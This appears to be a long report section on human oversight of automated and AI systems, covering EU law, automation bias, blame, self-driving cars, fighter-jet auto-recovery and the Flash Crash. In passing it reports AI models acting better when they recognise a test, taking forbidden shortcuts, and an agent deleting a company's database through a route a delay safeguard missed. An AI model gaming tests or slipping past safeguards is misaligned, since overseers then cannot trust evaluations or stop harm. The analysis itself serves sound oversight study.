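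In a more recent experiment described earlier, the AI assistant for court judgments probably helped because a judgment is sound if each legal requirement is met, and reviewers could look up the citations for one requirement at a time. In another, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers checked an agent whose actions often looked harmless individually and broke the user's instructions only in combination. The volunteers needed to see the overall effect, which splitting the work would have hidden.

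Splitting an argument into steps also makes false alarms more likely. If a correct argument has 200 steps and the checkers wrongly object to 1% of correct steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. Someone then has to judge the objections, and may need to understand the whole argument after all.

### Models that recognise a test

A reviewer who cannot judge the work can try to judge the system that produced it, by testing the system beforehand and watching how it reasons and acts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on a literature review and 25 expert interviews. It finds that current oversight methods largely work for today's systems but depend on features that may not last. One such feature is that models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason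 in hidden internal states will become dominant.

The institute published that report in May 2026. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had found that many of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some change their behaviour. In peralice's small and tentative experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task. When the prompt began with a line announcing a test of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model can tell it is being tested. In AISI's tests, two other Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety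 research, but AISI said it could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

### If AI helps the reviewer

Every method for helping a weaker judge invites the objection that the person is still relying on an AI's judgement instead of their own. Suppose an engineer approves an AI's design for a bridge because an AI critic found no fault in it. The critic may be wrong, so the engineer asks another AI to check the critic, and then another to check that one. The engineer's own judgement never determines whether the bridge is safe. The automated checks on agents' commands in the previous section also rely on one AI system to decide whether to trust another.

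Adding layers of critics helps less than it seems to, because critics can miss the same faults. If each critic misses 10% of faults and they fail independently, three critics together miss 0.1%. But if half of each critic's misses are faults that no current model can detect, three critics together miss just over 5%, and a hundred would do hardly any better.

People rely on things they cannot check themselves, often with good reason. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Trusting Lean is reasonable because its kernel is small enough for specialists to inspect and other programmers have written independent checkers. Xena notes that Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through, which is a reason to use more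 than one checker. The engineer could have similar grounds for trusting an AI critic if it had found the faults in many other designs whose weaknesses were already known.

A track record like this covers only the kind of work that people tested the critic on. If a critic finds all of 300 known faults, it probably misses fewer than 1% of similar faults. But people can't assemble such a test from work that nobody understands, and a critic that detects a test may check more thoroughly than it would on real work. The case for trusting the critic therefore gets weaker as the work moves further beyond what people can do.

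The chain of checkers can stop sooner if it reaches something a person can verify directly, such as a definition, a citation or the result of a new experiment. The engineer could refuse designs that rest on an AI's opinion and require a structural calculation that standard software can repeat, then load a test section until it breaks. That takes longer and rules out some good designs. It also requires engineers who still know what the calculation should contain, and they may be harder to find if years of relying on AI have weakened that skill.

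## What does the law ask of human overseers, and who takes the blame?

An engineer who approves an AI's bridge design may be held responsible if the bridge collapses, even if nobody could have checked the design properly. What the engineer can reasonably do depends on the employer and the software company, and the law has begun to set out the duties of both to the people who oversee AI. The most detailed rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, including software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers and AI that keeps products such as lifts safe.

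### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's official text of *Article 14*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, has five paragraphs. The first requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Under the second, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both.

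The fourth paragraph lists five things the system must enable a reviewer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Cases and experiments from earlier sections show how each can fail.

| What the reviewer must be able to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Only 18 of 48 participants said they had noticed a diagnostic AI's decline |
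| Remain aware of automation bias | Reminders to verify did not reduce errors in a flight simulator |
| Interpret the output correctly | Radiologists counted the same evidence twice |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Recruiters and lenders often disagreed with a biased AI but still made biased choices |
| Stop the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar | An agent deleted PocketOS's database within nine seconds |

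Article 14 requires the provider to help reviewers "remain aware" of automation bias, which is easier than reducing it. In Skitka's flight experiments, teaching people about the bias only partly helped. The article also sets no minimum time for a review and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A court could read the word "effectively" in the article as requiring proof that reviewers catch errors, but the wording leaves this unclear.

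Most of Article 14 does not require a human in the loop, so a system that acts by itself while a person watches could comply. The fifth paragraph is stricter and covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will confirm 4% of false matches. If the second person simply agrees with the first one's verdict, the figure stays at 20%.

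This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the value of the two-person check will depend heavily on how often governments use the exception.

Another article requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says exactly who this reviewer is. McClune writes that companies usually pick someone they already had, and that some now pay former senior staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them.

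### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law. That law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. It sets these dates:

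- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover.
- 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for older systems intended for public authorities.

Other systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool that goes on sale to private employers in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 14, which gives its provider a reason to avoid significant design changes.

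### The word "solely"

An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts some automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a loan can be such a decision. The article allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

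Suppose a bank's software rejects 200 loan applications a day, and a clerk confirms each rejection with a click. The bank can argue that the clerk made the decisions, so Article 22 does not apply. If the argument succeeds, the applicants are worse off than if the bank had used no clerk, because they lose the right to demand a proper human review.

European regulators anticipated this trick. Their guidance, quoted by University of Michigan professor Ben Green in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), says oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. By that standard, the bank's decisions are still fully automated. The EU's highest court narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a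 credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score.

The trick may still work in practice, because an applicant with a refusal letter cannot tell how long the clerk spent on the case. Even the bank's own records might not show whether the clerk's review was meaningful. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a paper discussed below, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate would be the same whether officers caught all of the system's mistakes and overrode nothing else, or overrode it more or less at random and added errors.

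*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the vast majority of AI systems probably fall outside Article 22 because people have some part in the decisions. It goes too far when it suggests that this leaves those affected without "any GDPR protection", since they can still ask to see and correct their data. The paper also identifies the same incentive in a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn. The directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company could gain by describing its system as having a human in the loop.

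### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. Second, the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend an unreliable tool by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and if that decision turns out badly, the agency and the tool's supplier can blame the official.

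A 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, *State v. Loomis*, illustrates the argument. Eric Loomis objected that a judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending by a method its maker kept secret. The court allowed judges to use such scores, partly because they could weigh other information and disagree with the program. It also required written warnings about the program's limitations. The ruling did not depend on any measurement of whether judges actually correct the program's mistakes.

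Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision in question and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review both, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Under current policies, a benefits office can usually say that its human reviewers make the system more accurate without testing whether they do. It could test this by giving caseworkers 1,000 old claims, 100 of which the software had decided wrongly, to review under normal time pressure. If they corrected 30 of the errors but changed 40 correct decisions to wrong ones, the office could not say that they had improved accuracy.

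The proposal has drawbacks. A delay harms people if the officials who now make the decisions are worse than the algorithm. An agency's written justification can also be as empty as a clerk's routine approval, and few members of the public have time to read one. Finally, a trial on 1,000 claims would not reveal a failure that occurs once in 100,000. The first two problems seem manageable if the agency has to publish its test results, because journalists and claimants' lawyers would have figures to challenge. The AI Act will require public bodies, among others, to describe their oversight measures in an assessment of how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights, but a description does not show that the measures work.

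### What Europe's data protection staff found

Some of this criticism now comes from inside the EU's institutions. Staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, wrote *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper, which is not official policy, lists mistaken assumptions about oversight, several of which concern employers more than reviewers.

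Legal requirements for human oversight assume that reviewers have the authority to decide. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The requirements also assume that reviewers will want to reduce harm. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported, many employees processed debt notices without proper review. Performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

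The paper also rejects the idea that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case, since it may not recognise that the case is unusual. It proposes, among other remedies, a "presumption of automation by default", under which an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it made the decisions itself. This would remove most of the advantage of adding a token human. Like Green, the Supervisor's staff favour public evaluation before an agency adopts a system, and they say that systems that violate fundamental rights should be banned rather than given a human reviewer.

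### Appeal, dignity and accountability

Defenders of oversight reply that Green judges it mainly by whether reviewers catch errors. Evidence that reviewers miss errors does not refute the earlier argument for having an official who can explain a decision and take responsibility for it.

A reviewer is also more likely to decide correctly on appeal. A clerk who confirms 200 refusals a day has only the information the software used, while someone who hears an appeal has one case, a specific complaint and perhaps a letter from a landlord that was never in the database. A right to appeal can therefore be worth keeping even where routine approval achieves nothing. But it helps only those who use it, and people who are ill, frightened or unable to read the refusal letter may not.

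*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) supports a broader version of this reply. Article 14 focuses on the relationship between a reviewer and a machine, but Banks argues that good oversight depends more on relationships between people, including those between reviewers and the people their decisions affect. For example, a confident score may discourage a professional from asking a colleague's opinion. The essay is theoretical and does not test whether more contact with colleagues raises the catch rate.

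These defences depend on the official having real power to change the decision. If the official lacks that power, holding them accountable only moves the blame away from whoever has it.

### Oversight as reassurance

Companies also mention human oversight to make people trust a product. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They recommend asking how the person affects decisions and what evidence there is of that effect. They also warn against confusing training feedback with oversight. People who grade a model's answers during training are part of a real feedback loop, but they do not check the finished system's decisions about a patient or a borrower.

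Sometimes a machine does part of the work attributed to humans. McClune cites a September 2026 report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A customer who heard only that humans reviewed the answers could not have known this. A vendor can support a claim of human review with figures, such as how many planted errors its reviewers caught and how long they spent on each case.

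### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the system's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Designers, managers, software and operators share control of such a system, but the operator is the easiest to see.

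One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice disrupted the plane's airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little training for that situation had to fly by hand. They did not recognise that the plane had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The Supervisor's staff point out that the phrase "pilot error" can hide poor training, confusing displays and pressure from management. They want investigators to ask why the organisation's procedures did not help the operator intervene in time.

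The AI Act places the duties in Article 14 on companies and public bodies, not on individual reviewers, but reviewers may still get the blame. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that if a system causes harm, how closely the person overseeing it followed the instructions will matter. That is reasonable if the instructions are realistic. But a provider could tell reviewers to check every output carefully, knowing that nobody has time to, and later say that the reviewer broke the rules.

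### The death in Tempe

In the crash described earlier, on the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on a personal phone. Vasquez's lawyers said that Vasquez was only listening to the show and had been looking at a work device.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the collision, did not accept that. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road while distracted by a personal phone, and that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision or reduced its force. So Vasquez differs from a reviewer who never had a chance to prevent the harm.

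The investigators also found serious failures at Uber. The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. Each time it changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Managers could review recordings of the drivers but rarely did. The Board said poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and a lack of measures against their complacency had contributed to the crash, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

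In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The company settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, received three years of supervised probation, and was the only person convicted.

The case only partly fits Elish's idea of a crumple zone. Vasquez's conduct was dangerous, and a court could fairly punish it. The idea does fit how the blame was divided, because the one criminal conviction went to the person with the least influence over the design of the car and the job. Research had long shown that attention fades during long periods of monitoring, so Uber could have expected some of its drivers to look away.

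Suppose a company's test drivers are distracted 5% of the time. Nobody will be watching during one emergency in 20, whoever the drivers are. Prosecuting one of them may make the others more careful. If each car had a second person who was independently distracted 5% of the time, nobody would be watching during one emergency in 400. The real benefit would be smaller, because two people can distract each other. But drivers could not have achieved it by trying harder, because Uber decided how many people sat in the car.

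## Which decisions should people keep, and which are safer without them?

Uber asked a person to watch a self-driving car and take over if it failed. The US Air Force has reversed those roles in its F-16 fighters, where a pilot flies and a computer takes over if the plane is about to hit the ground.

### A computer that takes the controls

F-16 pilots can faint in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate so closely on a target that they forget the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the plane's predicted path with a map of the terrain and pulls the plane up if the pilot does not do so in time. According to Defence Blog, the pilot does not have to do anything but can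 override the system.

The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it had saved two pilots within four months. In the first rescue, it pulled the plane out of a steep strafing dive a split second before impact. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes another rescue, of a trainee who had lost consciousness. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts are undated, so the higher one may be more recent.

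The organisations reporting these rescues developed the system together. Their count is still good evidence, because an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died without the system. But it does not show how often the system failed to act or pulled up needlessly, which makes it harder to judge the laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

One design rule that Air Combat Command lists is that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Because it waits until the pilot has almost no chance of recovering, it should rarely override a pilot who is in control. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and if the system interfered each time, they would have a reason to switch it off, as many users of coding agents switched off approval prompts.

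### Driverless cars

Auto GCAS takes over for a few seconds, but Waymo's cars do all of the driving. They had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. In its own analysis, Waymo found 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020. The human figure includes the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without them, the reduction would be about 74%.

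Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, found nearly the same. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes overall among those serious enough to report to the police. The 68% figure rests on only 64 Waymo crashes, and the researchers had to judge which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported. They also relied on Waymo for the mileage, so the two analyses are not fully independent.

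Both analyses compare the machine alone with people alone, so they cannot show whether a Waymo with an attentive safety driver would do even better. But IIHS notes that drivers who supervise partly automated cars tire of watching and often trust the technology too much.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out human crashes on freeways, where its own cars had problems. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Separately, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other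 markets too.

Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction, a pause and software corrections. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo issued a recall in November for the closed-lane problem but was still working on the remedy. Nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, so counting injury crashes could not have revealed the fault.

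When a human driver misreads a closure sign, only that driver makes the mistake, but Waymo's cars share software and can all make the same one. A recall covered all 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Sharing software also allows a good correction to reach every car.

The two sets of facts are compatible because they concern different decisions. On city streets, the evidence favours letting the car drive without a person's approval, and no remote reviewer could approve each lane change in time. People took days to decide whether the cars belong on freeways, using reports of what had happened. People also have a role in the driving itself, since remote staff can help a car that gets into difficulty.

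### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest. The trouble began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Most of the following sequence comes from the official account by two US regulators, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. Times are Eastern.

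| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:45:28 | The program has sold about 35,000. Buy orders have fallen below 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's computer pauses trading in the contract. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. Prices stabilise and soon start to rise. |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sell for one cent. |
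| 3:08 | E-mini prices are nearly back to where they were before the fall. |

The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. As volume rose, it sold faster, even though fewer and fewer people wanted to buy.

The pause guarded against a further chain reaction. Many investors leave "stop orders", which tell the exchange to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If stop orders were about to move the E-mini price by more than six index points, the exchange's computer stopped all E-mini trades for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price.

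CME Group, which runs the exchange, argues in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) that the pause drew in buyers, noting that it came exactly at the day's low. The timing supports this, but CME was praising its own safeguard, and nobody can know what prices would have done without it. FIA, a futures industry trade association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but that far fewer orders were waiting than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after major news.

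A trading program can send new orders within five seconds, but a person can hardly find out what is going on in that time. Today's market-wide halts give people longer. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that a 7% or 13% fall in the market stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 p.m., and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. In 2010 the first threshold was 10%, which the crash did not reach. Trading in an individual share now also pauses if its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes.

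A pause has to cover every route. Accenture's shares traded at one cent even though the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in them more than a minute and a half earlier, because orders went to other venues that had not. PocketOS similarly lost its database because Railway's 48-hour delay did not apply to the older interface that the agent used.

A trading halt hurts anyone who urgently needs to sell, and traders may rush to sell before the market reaches the threshold. But stopping a market for 15 minutes does little damage, while a car stopped in a freeway lane or a plane in a dive can do serious damage in that time.

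### Five tests for placing a person

These cases, together with the failures in earlier sections, suggest five questions to ask before making an action wait for a person.

1. Can anyone undo the action? If a mistake is cheap to reverse, a person can usually correct it afterwards, and approval beforehand adds little.
2. Is it safe to wait? A reviewer needs time, and something will happen while they think. If delay itself could be disastrous, someone has to set the limits in advance.
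3. Are the requests rare enough to get attention? A person can study three requests a week, but not three hundred an hour.
4. Does the reviewer have independent information? Otherwise they can only judge whether the machine's account sounds right.
5. Can anyone measure the catch rate? If not, nobody will know whether the reviewer is helping.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out overlapping preconditions that partly build on the four conditions for effective oversight in the first section. Their framework describes what makes oversight work once an organisation has assigned it, while the questions about undoing and waiting help an organisation decide whether to assign it.

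The answers do not add up to a score. An irreversible action that can safely wait should normally have a human in the loop. If the reviewer lacks time or information, the organisation should provide what is missing before it relies on the approval. An action that cannot wait may have to be automatic, within narrow limits like those of Auto GCAS. The table applies the questions to three very different decisions.

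| | An agent's routine file edit | Its deletion of a live database | A nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, from saved versions | Only with separate backups | No |
| Is it safe to wait? | Yes, but work stops | Yes, for the price of some storage | Yes, if enough forces would survive an attack |
| Are requests rare? | No | Yes, in most companies | Yes |
| Is there independent information? | Yes, the code and its tests | Yes, if the reviewer looks up the database | Only with separate sensors and time to consult them |
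| Can anyone measure the catch rate? | Yes | Yes, with planted requests | Only in exercises |

Suppose an agent makes 400 edits a day in a test copy of some software. At 15 seconds each, a person would need 100 minutes to approve them, and would probably have stopped reading them by the end. Saved versions, automatic tests and a review of the finished work would protect the user better. But an edit needs stricter treatment if saving it immediately changes a website that customers are using, or alters the agent's own permissions.

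Deleting a live database is the clearest case for requiring human approval, because the request is unusual and waiting another day does no harm. The approval screen should show the database's name and who is using it. This information should come from the hosting company's records, because the agent may be mistaken about what it is deleting.

A delay after approval gives people a second chance to catch mistakes. In the first section's example, the reviewer missed five of 20 mistaken deletions. If a company takes a database offline immediately but keeps the data for two days, any customers who still need it will soon complain. If their complaints reveal four of the five mistakes, only one database is lost for good. The complaints also don't depend on the judgment of the agent or the reviewer.

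The decision to launch nuclear weapons does badly on the last question, because nobody can measure how well leaders distinguish real attacks from false alarms. Automating the decision would not solve this, because nobody can measure an automatic launcher's error rate either, and its first mistake could kill millions of people. A leader who wrongly waits may still be able to retaliate, but missiles cannot be called back after a mistaken launch. This difference is a strong reason to require human approval for any launch while allowing anyone in the chain to stop one.

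The table also shows what would make that approval more useful. A leader whose country would lose its missiles by waiting is under pressure to trust a warning. Weapons that could survive an attack, such as those on submarines, reduce that pressure and so improve the decision without changing who makes it. Separate sensors help for the same reason. A rule requiring a leader's signature does not by itself provide survivable weapons or separate sensors.

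### Four arrangements compared

Many organisations have options between approving everything and approving nothing. They can ask people to approve a plan, ask them to approve only irreversible actions, let a program stop dangerous actions, or check the results afterwards.

| Arrangement | Where it works best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approving plans | Work with a purpose the user understands | Steps that the agent improvises later |
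| Approving irreversible acts only | Rare, costly actions that can wait | Acts that a program wrongly treats as reversible |
| Automatic stops | Dangers that are fast and easy to define | Dangers that nobody described in advance |
| Audits afterwards | Frequent mistakes that people can repair | The first disaster |

People seem able to review plans attentively, since Claude Code's users reject them at a high rate. Reviewing a plan also lets a person object to the goal, which checking a single command seldom does. The plan can set limits on what the agent does later, for example by allowing it to change the booking page but not stored data, and a program can require new approval before the agent exceeds them. At PocketOS, the agent would then have had to ask a person what to do when the credential failed.

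Requiring a person to approve irreversible acts protects against the worst outcomes, but only if few acts need approval. In the earlier example of a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day, about 80 would be irreversible, and many of those would be ordinary emails. A person who has to approve 80 acts a day will soon start approving them without reading them. The company should require approval only for acts that are irreversible and could do serious harm if done by mistake, such as making large payments or deleting customers' data.

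Automatic stops work at any hour and at any speed. They are safest where stopping does little harm, and in those cases a program can stop an action without asking anyone. It is usually better to have a person decide whether to restart, because a stop loses most of its value if users can casually override it. But an automatic stop depends on how its designers defined danger, and a persistent agent may find a way around it that they overlooked.

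Audits can reveal problems that no single decision shows. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between overseeing individual outputs as they appear and "systemic" oversight, in which developers look at records over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. An auditor with 5,000 decisions can see that software is rejecting too many women, which a recruiter reviewing one applicant cannot. Audits also give people time to investigate.

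However, they depend on good records and follow-up. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo because the company voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Other companies do not, so nobody can tell how often their cars crash per mile. Follow-up matters because a correction can fail. In November 2026, federal investigators began looking into Waymos that had passed stopped school buses. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed a fix.

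For an agent that works on live software, the best choice is probably a combination. The user approves a plan, a program blocks actions outside it, a person approves the few remaining actions that could destroy something valuable, and an auditor checks a sample of the rest. These checks also improve one another, since an audit can show where an automatic stop needs a new threshold, as the Flash Crash did. The risk is that everyone relies on somebody else to catch problems. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they wrote down the duties of two designated overseers and found that a responsibility could easily end up with neither. Each check therefore needs a named owner and a test of how well it works with the others switched off.

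### Do sensible exceptions add up to losing control?

Every exception here has a good reason, and the next one will too. The Air Force has already followed its system for preventing ground collisions with one for preventing collisions in the air, and Weber describes a third that combines the two. A society could hand over one decision after another, gain from each change, and find that people no longer decide anything important. The five tests would not prevent this, because they are applied to one decision at a time.

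The number of approvals is a poor measure of control. A pilot with Auto GCAS still chooses where to fly and what to attack. California's officials approve none of the turns a Waymo makes, yet they took the whole driverless fleet off the state's freeways. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown had very little control, even though they had a say in every action. People lose almost nothing by giving up such approvals, and doing so can free them to focus on the decisions that set a system's purpose and limits.

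That reply works only as long as people can still reject the whole system. California could easily bar Waymo from freeways because passengers had other ways to travel. If almost nobody could drive any more, the same order might strand a city's residents, so officials would hesitate to give it even though they still had the legal power. Reasonable exceptions could add up to a loss of control in this way, which connects with the earlier argument that institutions listen to people partly because they need them.

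Someone therefore has to examine the exceptions together as well as individually. A hospital or ministry could keep a public list of the decisions it has handed to machines, and let each permission expire unless people renew it. It could also practise working without the system for a day to see whether switching the system off is still a real option. These measures cost money, and an organisation in a hurry will be tempted to renew everything on the list without reading it, much as a tired reviewer approves commands without checking them. An outside body with the power to refuse renewals would help prevent this.

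People should keep some decisions even if a machine passes every test. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and a government that replaced them all with obedient machines would remove that limit on its power. A lower error rate would not make up for this, because the danger is that the machines would carry out unlawful orders correctly.

In other cases, it helps to decide in advance who must prove what. Sataua reports that California's restriction will last until Waymo can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. If Waymo cannot show this, it will not regain permission, and people will continue to do the driving on the freeway.
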